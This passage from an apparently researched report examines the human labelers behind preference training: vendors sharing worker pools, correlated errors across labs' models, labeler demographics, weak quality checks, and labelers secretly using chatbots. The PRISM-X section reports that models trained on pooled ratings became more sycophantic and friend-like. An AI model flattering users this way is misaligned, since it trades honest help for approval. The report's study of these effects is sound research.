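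They propose two ways this could happen. Labelers who see violent and abusive material in safety work might also do ordinary preference work for the same vendor and carry the strain into it. Or the preference work might itself include conversations about abuse, violence or self-harm.

The idea that psychological strain on labelers changes their preference labels, and through them the model, has been proposed only as a hypothesis. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and little comes from preference work. Nobody has shown that strain changed any preference labels or a model trained on them.

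The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. Auditors would collect at least five answers per prompt from each model and measure, for example, how early validation appears and how much validation there is relative to practical redirection. A model that becomes unusually validating only when users are distressed would fit the hypothesis, while one that is equally warm across all four categories would count against it.

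A company's decision to make its chatbot comforting could produce the same pattern, so the audit can detect the pattern but not its cause. The planned pilot is an even less direct test because it would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose newly generated comparisons were judged by GPT-4o rather than by stressed labelers. The most direct test needs records of what each labeler saw, when they saw it, and which answers they then preferred. Vendors are the most likely to have those records.

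### When vendors share labelers

The calculation for four vendors assumed that their labelers had nothing in common. The best evidence on overlapping pools comes from psychology, where many laboratories recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues combined the records of seven laboratories in the US, Europe and Australia, covering 33,408 workers and 114,460 completed sessions (*The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, 2015).

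They estimated the size of the pool the way ecologists estimate fish populations, by checking how many individuals turn up twice. In their follow-up example, one large survey reached 9,950 workers and another, run over the same weeks, reached 3,014, of whom 1,839 had also taken the first. The first survey had therefore reached about 61% of the second one's participants. If it also reached 61% of everyone available, the pool was about 9,950 / 0.61, or 16,300 people.

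A more elaborate estimate, which allows for people joining and leaving, found that each of the seven laboratories could reach an average of about 7,300 workers in any quarter, compared with the 500,000 Amazon advertised. Together, the laboratories reached an estimated 11,800 people, whereas they would have reached around 51,000 if their pools had been separate. Of the workers in the records, 36% had worked for more than one of the laboratories.

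Larger batches increased the size of the pool, from about 3,400 workers for the smallest batches to 11,400 for the largest, but higher pay did not. Stewart and colleagues think the most active workers get to new tasks first and crowd out the rest. If the same happens at data vendors, a lab's small, urgent orders would tend to go to the same busy people each time.

Overlap undoes part of the benefit of multi-sourcing. Suppose that labels from one vendor still have an error correlation of 0.01, but that labels from different vendors now have a correlation of 0.005 because some of the same people work for both. The effective sample size of the four-vendor order becomes

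10,000 / (1 + 2,499 × 0.01 + 7,500 × 0.005) ≈ 158

instead of 385. If the four vendors used exactly the same pool in the same way, it would be back to 99, and the lab would have paid for three extra security reviews.

Vendors have not published how far their pools overlap. Mechanical Turk's 2015 figures don't apply directly to today's expert vendors, because it was an open marketplace for short surveys and they interview and test people. But Mercor has a similar gap between registered and active workers, and contractors who wait weeks for tasks have good reason to sign up with several vendors. Scale also once found its engineers through Mercor, so a lab that buys from two vendors may still get work from the same people.

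### Do labs that share vendors come to share faults?

The theoretical case for worrying comes from work on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm ranks the candidates itself instead, it gets an independent opinion on who is best. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there are cases in which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

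Labs could be in a similar position if one vendor's data are the best available. Each lab would be right to buy them, but users who check one lab's chatbot against another's would get a less independent second opinion. The analogy is limited because the firms in the model lose out by wanting the same candidates, whereas two labs' chatbots can give the same correct answer without either lab losing anything.

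In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. They divided the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected by chance. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people, chance alone would lead both to fail the same 1%, so an observed rate of 3% gives a ratio of 3. On three fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made failures more alike. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects that depended on how the researchers adapted it. However, the systems in these experiments shared whole datasets, while two labs with the same vendor normally buy different data from it.

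Models from different labs make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. The analysis didn't include who supplied the human feedback. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. The paper lists similar RLHF, overlapping web data and similar architectures as possible causes, but doesn't test which of them explains the correlations.

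Some evidence suggests that preference training itself contributes to shared errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that the trend is stronger among models trained to follow instructions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same model before and after preference training. For the smaller Tulu 3 model, the correlation between the errors of separate copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80. By the effective sample size formula, that reduces ten copies from the equivalent of about 1.7 independent forecasters to 1.2. But these were copies of one model, and GPT-4o had supplied preference ratings for it, so the result shows that preference training can make a model's answers more uniform, not that two labs' models grow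 more alike because the same people judged both.

Some claims about similarity between models have also been too strong. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reply that much of the measured similarity arises because the models are answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

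No published study has directly tested whether labs that share vendors end up with models that make the same mistakes. To test this, a lab could have one vendor compare the same set of answers twice, in separate batches, and a second vendor compare them once, all under the same guidelines. It would then train a copy of one base model on each batch of labels. If the two models trained on the first vendor's labels made the same mistakes more often than models trained on different vendors' labels, the vendor would be the likely cause. Outsiders would find this hard to test with existing models because labs keep secret which vendor supplied which data.

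## Who the labelers are and whose judgments are learned

Labelers pass on whatever they have in common to the models trained on their feedback, so it matters who they are. Labs have seldom described their labelers in detail, and the best-known descriptions are several years old.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives one of the fullest accounts of labelers. It describes the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork to write example answers and rank the model's attempts. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison.

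Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. The nationality percentages fit 18 replies: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Lodoen and Orchard put the combined share of Filipinos and Bangladeshis at 50%, but the survey's figures add up to 44%. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, nobody was over 64, and almost 90% had a university degree. About half the team didn't reply, so the full group may have been rather different.

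The pool had also changed quickly. Two years earlier, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported that the labelers on an OpenAI summarization project were more likely to be white and American.

OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers, aiming for about 75% on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. For legal reasons it could not hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues therefore acknowledge that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the labelers'.

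The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI hired a second group from the same sources but without the screening test. Its members agreed with one another 77% of the time and liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of labelers in the group left out.

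A loss of under three points suggests that labelers are largely interchangeable. But everyone in these tests was recruited through Upwork or Scale, so the tests could not have detected preferences common to people recruited in those ways.

In its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026). It picked people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, didn't filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

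*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 labelers made the 169,352 comparisons in the dataset Anthropic released, an average of nearly 1,500 each. According to Lodoen and Orchard, most of the labelers were white. The dataset does not show who made which comparison, so outsiders can't check whether a few people made most of them.

Public information about today's labelers comes mainly from the vendors' advertising. According to ifeng, Scale claims to have more than 700,000 people with college degrees, master's degrees or doctorates. Surge advertises lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court and musicians with platinum records. A buyer can't learn from such claims how old these people are, where they live or how many of them worked last month.

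### How much background changes a label

Researchers can test whether raters' backgrounds affect their ratings only if they know who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) records this information for 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited through Prolific in late 2023. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then typically held six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

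People from different places preferred different models. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this may be noise, because Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 participants produced quite different rankings.

People's backgrounds had a more modest influence on what they talked about. After controlling for conversation type, 11% of the estimated links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. People who raised the same subject still preferred different answers.

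PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a rival dataset, describes PRISM as too small to train separate versions of a model for individual countries.

In a much larger comparison, preferences varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the UK and US compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants under 35 but tenth among those aged 55 or over. This gap matters if most labelers are under 35, as they were at OpenAI in 2022.

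The smaller shifts may not mean much, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Petrova and colleagues also work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and stands to gain if labs decide they need carefully balanced samples. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, so ordinary conversations seem a poor way to find out what different groups consider safe.

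Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied more sensitive material. They had 1,095 Americans and Germans each rate five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities. A model without safety training had generated the answers. The percentages below come from an ordinal regression, so they presumably describe the odds of giving a higher rating.

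| Quality | Gender | Age | Politics | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men 18% lower than women | – | – | – |
| Stereotypical bias | Men 20.9% lower than women | – | – | – |
| Helpfulness | – | Ages 51–60 40.6% lower than younger people | – | – |
| Sensitivity | – | – | Conservatives 27.9% higher than liberals | Black participants 58% higher than white ones |
| Emotional awareness | – | – | Conservatives 27% higher than liberals | Black participants 44% higher than white ones |

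Some of these differences are large, but 13 of the 20 cells show no significant effect. Gender, politics and ethnicity had no detectable effect on whether people found an answer helpful, which is the judgment labs buy for most everyday tasks.

People within a group also disagreed a lot. Within each group that Ali and colleagues later used for training, agreement on toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hiring more women or more conservatives would shift the average rating, but people within each group would still disagree.

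Nationality is also a rough guide to people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as one for travel tips. Some answers leaned toward either traditional or secular values, and others toward either security or self-expression. Every country had many people on each side of both divides.

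Disagreement is also hard to tell from error. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, gathered more than 2.5 million safety ratings of only 1,340 conversations, from large and diverse groups of raters, to study how people differ. They still call for more work on separating sincere differences of belief from mistakes, badly designed tasks and poor material. If one group marks more answers as unsafe, its members may have noticed a danger that others missed, or they may have read the question differently.

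### From different labels to different models

To test whether such differences survive training, Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of seven modestly sized models on feedback from different groups, using the same number of ratings from each group. Training on liberals' ratings improved emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than training on conservatives' ratings. White participants' ratings gave a 4.7-point advantage over Black participants' on the same quality, and women's ratings gave a 3.4-point advantage over men's on toxicity.

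This is fairly direct evidence that the choice of labelers can change a model, because all the groups rated answers from the same set. But it covers only gender-related prompts, and the labs' models are far larger and learn from many other kinds of data.

The methods for collecting and combining ratings also had large effects. Keeping every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. A five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no question. These are relative figures, so they can't be compared directly with the percentage points above, but Ali and colleagues judge that these technical choices mattered more than recruitment. A lab could recruit a varied group and then lose much of the benefit by taking a majority vote.

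*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the importance of individual differences. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants returned to try four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model. Another was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together, and a third had also learned each person's own preferences. The fourth was a Llama model with a written description of the user in its instructions.

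| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with ordinary Llama (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on each person's preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's preferences together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three quarters of the improvement in ratings therefore came from the pooled feedback, and learning a person's own tastes added only 1.5 points. Part of the improvement came from longer answers. The two trained models were also more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants from all over the world tended to reward these traits, so a more diverse pool would not remove this bias.

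The pooled ratings in PRISM-X already came from dozens of countries, so the result doesn't show that a narrow pool of raters would have done equally well. One PRISM-X researcher is affiliated with Mercor.

A varied pool of labelers can still teach a model very little if the responses they choose between are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious labeler has to pick one of them, and the dataset doesn't record their preference for a religious reply.

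When Zhang and colleagues had models produce four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned toward traditional values. When they asked a model for four answers that represented diverse values, 60% of the sets did.

They then trained models on both kinds of answer set, using GPT-4o to pick the answers that best fitted a given value. Models trained on the usual sets expressed that value better than the original models only slightly more often than chance. With the varied sets, they did so roughly 70–90% of the time. The judge was the same throughout, so the difference came from the answers it had to choose from. So some of the narrowness that people might blame on labelers must come from the models that wrote the answers.

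Zhang and colleagues used the same method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labelers in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

Even training aimed at a particular country doesn't reliably make a model's answers more like those of people there. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measured how well models represented survey respondents before and after German and Mexican "cultural fine-tuning". Across 1,440 comparisons for demographic groups, the German version improved representation in 42.5% and worsened it in 49.7%. The Mexican version did no better, and neither version particularly improved representation of its own country. This is only indirect evidence about labelers.

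### One recruiter for several labs

How much does a lopsided pool matter? For any two groups, the resulting bias is the product of two gaps:

bias = (group's share of labelers − its share of users) × (difference between the groups' preferences)

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 35, but three quarters of the labelers are. If 60% of people under 35 and 45% of older people prefer a chatty answer, then 52.5% of users prefer it, compared with 56.25% of labelers. This 3.75-point bias is the 25-point difference in the share of people under 35 multiplied by the 15-point difference in preference (0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375). The bias would be zero if the two age groups had the same preferences or if the labelers had the same age mix as the users.

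Training can enlarge even a bias as small as 3.75 points. In the idealized calculation used earlier for the cheerful answer, with λ at 0.1, a model that starts out undecided would give the chatty answer about 73% of the time after training on the users' real preferences and about 93% of the time after training on the labelers' preferences.

If each lab recruited its own labelers, one might end up with too many young people and another with too many Americans. Labs that use the same vendor inherit the same imbalance unless they ask for a different mix. Vendors do recruit for particular projects, and one advertisement sought experts in the humor of North Americans in their early to mid teens. But a lab that doesn't specify a mix gets whoever the vendor finds easiest to recruit.

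Labelers often find the work through personal and professional networks. ifeng describes a screenwriter who heard about Mercor from a fellow writer, who had posted a recruitment link in a Writers Guild Facebook group. Such links tend to bring in people who resemble the existing workers. Handshake's network of students and graduates presumably brings in younger people than a network of retired professionals would.

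The need to be available at short notice then narrows the pool. On one Mercor project, managers announced that new tasks would arrive in half an hour, and workers dropped whatever they were doing to get a share before the tasks ran out. One labeler received an offer on a Sunday evening and had 45 minutes to join the induction call. People with full-time jobs would find this hard, so the labelers who complete the most work may well be the ones with the least other employment.

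A vendor's labelers may also have little in common with a project's users. The same labeler had to judge whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate in conversations with people who seemed to be practicing their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She could probably recognize bad English, but a Vietnamese teacher might have had a different idea of what was polite.

A requirement to work in English narrows the pool of labelers in every country. PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, but the study left out people who speak no English. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was also in English.

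Much of the research on this subject also depends on a single source of participants. PRISM, PRISM-X, Petrova and colleagues' comparison and Ali and colleagues' experiment all recruited their participants from Prolific. Outside the UK and US, Prolific's workers were heavily concentrated in Europe and North America, and Kirk and colleagues had to set quotas to stop a few countries from dominating. An English-speaking Kenyan who does online studies may have more in common with a British participant than with most other Kenyans. If so, these studies understate the differences between populations.

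The shift to credentialed professionals changes the sample again. About one in ten of the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey had only a high school education, and a vendor looking for cardiologists or former McKinsey consultants will exclude such people. The lab wants this for a question about drug interactions. But a professional who writes a rubric also decides how cautious an answer should be and how much jargon it may contain, and patients may disagree with their doctors about both.

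The experiments described here recruited people mainly for demographic variety rather than professional expertise, so they can't show how much a rubric depends on which doctor or consultant wrote it.

### When a pool needs to be representative

According to Coyne, whether labelers should resemble the public depends on which of three roles they have. They may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, meaning that their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers would have decided otherwise.

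| Role | Whom to choose | Is agreement a sign of quality? | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? |
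| Authority | A random and representative group | No | Should a chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? |

Coyne considers complaints about an unrepresentative labeler pool misplaced if the labelers only extend the designers' judgment. InstructGPT mostly fits this case, since OpenAI selected labelers who agreed with its researchers. On Coyne's view, it doesn't matter that the survey respondents included more Bangladeshis than Americans, provided they all applied the researchers' standards well. Critics can still object that OpenAI's researchers should not set those standards for everyone else.

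Expertise matters more than proportional representation when labelers judge facts, but diversity can still help. Members of a small group may be the only people who foresee how an answer could harm someone in their position, so a pool may need a few of them even if proportional sampling would include none. Proportions matter a great deal when labelers judge community standards. If 30% of a population finds a word offensive, a lab that wants to measure this needs a pool in which about 30% of labelers do.

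Whether a given agreement rate is good or bad therefore depends on what the labelers were supposed to do. The 27% of cases in which two InstructGPT labelers disagreed contain mistakes if the labelers were supposed to copy the researchers' judgments. But if they were supposed to show what the public thinks, those disagreements are part of what the data should record, and removing people who disagree would make the data less accurate.

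Coyne complains that labs often mix the roles. OpenAI screened candidate labelers for agreement with its researchers but also asked them how well they could judge speech about different cultural groups. In its instructions, the company asked for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". It did not explain whether labelers should apply company policy, their own views or those of the wider community, so they may have used different standards.

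Mixing roles can also obscure who is responsible. A company might defend a controversial answer by pointing to its labelers' independent judgment, even though it had selected them for agreeing with the company. Coyne compares this to laundering. Using a vendor makes shifting responsibility easier by adding another party to blame.

Commercial labelers are the least suited to act as an authority. One objection to giving labelers authority is that they answer to the designers, who set up the whole process. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then leave them alone. That reply may hold for a citizens' panel, but it is much less convincing for contractors whom a vendor recruited for their skills and can remove from a project at any time. These contractors also often don't know which company's model they are training, so they could hardly claim to speak for its users.

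Coyne thinks some decisions can be made without democratic approval, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its chatbot talks and keeping decisions with the designers makes it clearer whom to hold accountable. He recommends separate labeling processes for separate qualities, each with its own way of choosing labelers and combining their judgments. A lab could then have pharmacists check doses and a representative sample judge offensive language, but a single vendor supplying both kinds of labels would have to recruit in two quite different ways.

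## Pay, checking and the quality of labels

A labeler who skims two answers about ibuprofen and picks one at random gives the lab the same kind of record, an A or a B, as a pharmacist who thinks about them for ten minutes. Economists call this a hidden-effort problem, or moral hazard, because the buyer pays for care but can observe only the result.

When a lab buys data through a vendor, the vendor can monitor its labelers to some extent, but it earns money on the data that the lab accepts. If it rejects careless work that the lab would never have noticed, it has to pay someone to redo the work and earns nothing extra, at least until the lab investigates why its model isn't improving. Labelers paid a fixed fee per task earn more per hour by rushing. Those paid by the hour may take too long instead, so vendors set time limits, but tight limits also encourage rushing.

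### When careful work pays

Suppose a labeler gets $4 per comparison. Reading both answers properly takes eight minutes longer than skimming them, and at $20 an hour those minutes are worth $2.67. The vendor rechecks one comparison in ten and recognizes careless work half the time, so skimming carries a 5% risk. A labeler whom the vendor catches loses the $4 and any further work on the project. Purely in terms of money, care pays only if

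value of time saved < chance of detection × (fee for the task + value of future work)

For careful work to be worthwhile here, the future work has to be worth at least about $49 (2.67 / 0.05 − 4) more than what the labeler could earn elsewhere. If the vendor doubled its rechecks, $23 would be enough. But if the labeler expects the project to end tomorrow, future work is worth almost nothing, and careful work won't be worthwhile even with the stricter checks.

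Many people do careful work out of pride or habit, so the formula exaggerates how much workers shirk. Still, it shows that a vendor can encourage care by checking more, paying more or offering steadier work.

### How the usual checks fail

Vendors and platforms often mix in test questions with known answers. With ten two-choice questions and a pass mark of eight, someone who guesses passes only about 5% of the time. This works for factual questions, but on matters of taste the "known" answer is just the lab's opinion. A conscientious labeler who agrees with the lab 75% of the time, roughly the level OpenAI aimed for with InstructGPT, would fail 47% of the time. Lowering the pass mark to six would pass 92% of such labelers, but also 38% of guessers.

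People can also look up the answers. In August 2018, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues asked 576 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) four questions about US politics and told them not to search for the answers (*The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, 2020). The survey was open only to US residents, but some people took it from abroad. They scored as well as the legitimate respondents but spent 81 seconds on the questions instead of 30, so they had probably looked up the answers.

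Another check compares labelers with each other. It misses errors that everyone shares, and it rewards conformity. Suppose 70% of careful readers prefer answer A and 30% prefer B. A labeler who prefers B and says so will agree with only 30% of colleagues, while one who guesses the popular choice will agree with 70%. If people can be dropped from the project for low agreement, they have good reason to report what they think others will say. If this pushed the share choosing A up to 95%, most of the real disagreement would disappear from the data, and the reward model would learn a gap of about 2.9 between the answers instead of 0.85.

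Vendors also pay experienced labelers to review other people's work. The reviewers' effort is just as hard to observe, and a reviewer who approves everything gets through more items. Fluent text makes bad work hard to spot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), two people judged whether survey answers came from a language model. They passed 11 respondents who had admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting pointed to it, and suspected 6 others for whom there was no such evidence.

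Monitoring software records activity, which is a poor measure of thought. At Mercor, a program called Insightful prompts labelers to confirm they are still working if they haven't typed for a few minutes, and the company may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive, according to Dzieza. A lawyer reading a long contract would look idle. Labelers can switch the program off, and one screenwriter did so while reading instructions to make himself look faster. When he ran over the time limit, he stopped the clock and kept working without pay. If many people do this, the vendor's records will understate how long the work takes, and managers may conclude that the limit is generous.

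Approval ratings, the share of a worker's past tasks that buyers accepted, have become almost useless for screening workers on MTurk. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* explains that academic researchers normally have to pay everyone who finishes a study, so careless workers and even bots rarely have their work rejected. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, a study of the platform in 2024, found that requiring a 95% rating gave practically no better data than setting no minimum.

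### Labelers who use language models

A language model lets a labeler hand in work that looks careful with hardly any effort. Data vendors strictly forbid this, by Dzieza's account, because they are selling human expertise. (Some buyers allow it. The team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, let its annotators consult search engines and leading chatbots.)

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) made the first well-known estimate of how often crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. Around June 1, 2023, the researchers paid MTurk workers $1 each to summarize medical abstracts in about 100 words. They trained a classifier on human summaries from an older study and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts, then ran it on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It attributed 46% of them to a language model (95%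 confidence interval 31% to 61%), or 33% (20% to 45%) when it counted only near-certain cases. The intervals are wide because there were so few summaries. Keystroke records support the classifier, which labeled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

The follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), used the same task on Prolific. About a third of 168 workers appeared to use a model. In a second experiment with 720 people, an estimated 27.6% used one when the researchers took no precautions. The estimate fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a model and showed them the abstract only as an image, so they couldn't copy the text. Of the 31 workers who showed the most reliable signs of using a model, only 11 admitted it.

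The AI-written summaries also scored better on a standard measure of quality, keeping 40% of the abstract's essential keywords against 31% for human ones, but they were much more similar to one another. A vendor that rated summaries by keywords would have rewarded the workers who broke the rules. Honest workers might not have improved the score either. Among summaries that the classifier judged human, those by people the researchers had directly asked to avoid AI contained fewer keywords.

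In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk for admitting they used AI or for copying and pasting in a way that strongly suggested it. On Prolific, asking people not to use AI brought the figure down to zero in a group of 50.

Blocking copy and paste on MTurk worked less well. At least 27.5% of respondents still seemed to use a model, and 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Suspected AI users were not faster than other respondents. They typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers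 from crowdworkers. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of those took unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. Six had kept suspect answers in their data without treating them differently.

Far fewer surveys seem to come from AI agents that complete the whole questionnaire. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected automation in 11–16% of cases on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. Most of the automation looked like old-fashioned scripts. Prolific paid for the study and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports an objection from Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents can pass as survey respondents. He said outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't let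 them use its detector.

| Study | Platform and date | People | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, June 2023 | 44 | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | 168 | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, summer 2025 | 50 | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, summer 2025 | 49 | 83.7% |

The drop on Prolific may reflect the difference in tasks rather than greater honesty among participants. Summarizing a medical abstract is tedious and a chatbot does it well, whereas the drone survey asked for opinions. In one pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), although many may have had innocent reasons.

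No published study has measured AI use among the labelers of Surge, Scale or Mercor. The companies' screening may keep it low, as may the much better pay that experts risk losing. But AI use would be harder to detect in preference work than in a survey, because a labeler could photograph two answers, ask a chatbot which is better and click on its choice without pasting anything.

Careless labelers who click at random mostly add noise, but labelers who consult the same chatbot all import its preferences and agree with each other. Even open use of AI can shift the data. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators classified people's reasons for their views, some with suggestions from a GPT model. One category, basing decisions on data, was nearly five times as common with the suggestions as without them, although a human had reviewed every label. A lab that trained and tested its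 model on such labels could mistake agreement with a chatbot for agreement with people.

### One platform's trouble, many buyers' data

MTurk's decline shows what can happen when many buyers depend on one source of workers. By 2016 it supplied data for nearly half the studies in top psychology journals, according to *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*. In the summer of 2018, researchers in different fields suddenly began to see nonsensical answers. The main cause turned out to be people outside the US who hid their location to get into surveys meant for Americans, though many had suspected bots.

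Kennedy and colleagues re-examined 38 of their own surveys, with 24,930 respondents. The share of respondents who were abroad or hiding their location peaked at about 20% in 2018, but it had already been above 15% in April 2015, so the researchers had been collecting such data for years without noticing. In the August 2018 survey, 2.8% of legitimate respondents failed at least one quality check, compared with 23.9% of those who hid their location and 32% of those who were openly abroad.

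The bad answers also changed results. Party preference and political ideology had a correlation of 0.86 among legitimate respondents, but about 0.45 among those who hid their location. The psychologists Chmielewski and Kucker collected data in four waves before, during and after that summer. Well-established findings failed to replicate in their data, though screening out suspicious respondents helped.

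Screening has since become less effective. *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* presented people with 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should tend to reject the other. On MTurk, over 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, and neither attention checks nor recruiting only workers with good reputations solved the problem. On Prolific and a rival called Connect, most pairs were negatively correlated, as expected.

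The quality of answers differs between platforms even when the pay is the same. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, paid participants $0.96 each on three platforms and calculated the cost per participant who gave meaningful answers, including the platforms' fees. It was $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch and $4.36 on MTurk. Given the fees, this implies that roughly two thirds of participants on Prolific gave meaningful answers, but only about a quarter on MTurk.

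Douglas and colleagues had no ties to any platform, but an earlier comparison that ranked Prolific first was run by researchers connected with Prolific. CloudResearch pointed out that these researchers had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters. The researchers then added a second study with the filters on before republishing.

Expert vendors screen people more strictly than MTurk does, but a lab that relies on one vendor is in much the same position as the psychologists who relied on MTurk. If people find a way past the vendor's entry test, several labs could receive bad data at once, and the labs would find it difficult to compare their experiences because they keep their suppliers secret.

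### Does higher pay buy better work?

Classic experiments suggest that higher pay increases the amount of work people do but not its quality. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied what MTurk workers earned for simple tasks. Better-paid workers completed more tasks but were no more accurate. These workers also thought their work was worth more, so Mason and Watts concluded that they were no more motivated by the higher rate. Paying for completed quotas produced better work for less money than paying for each item.

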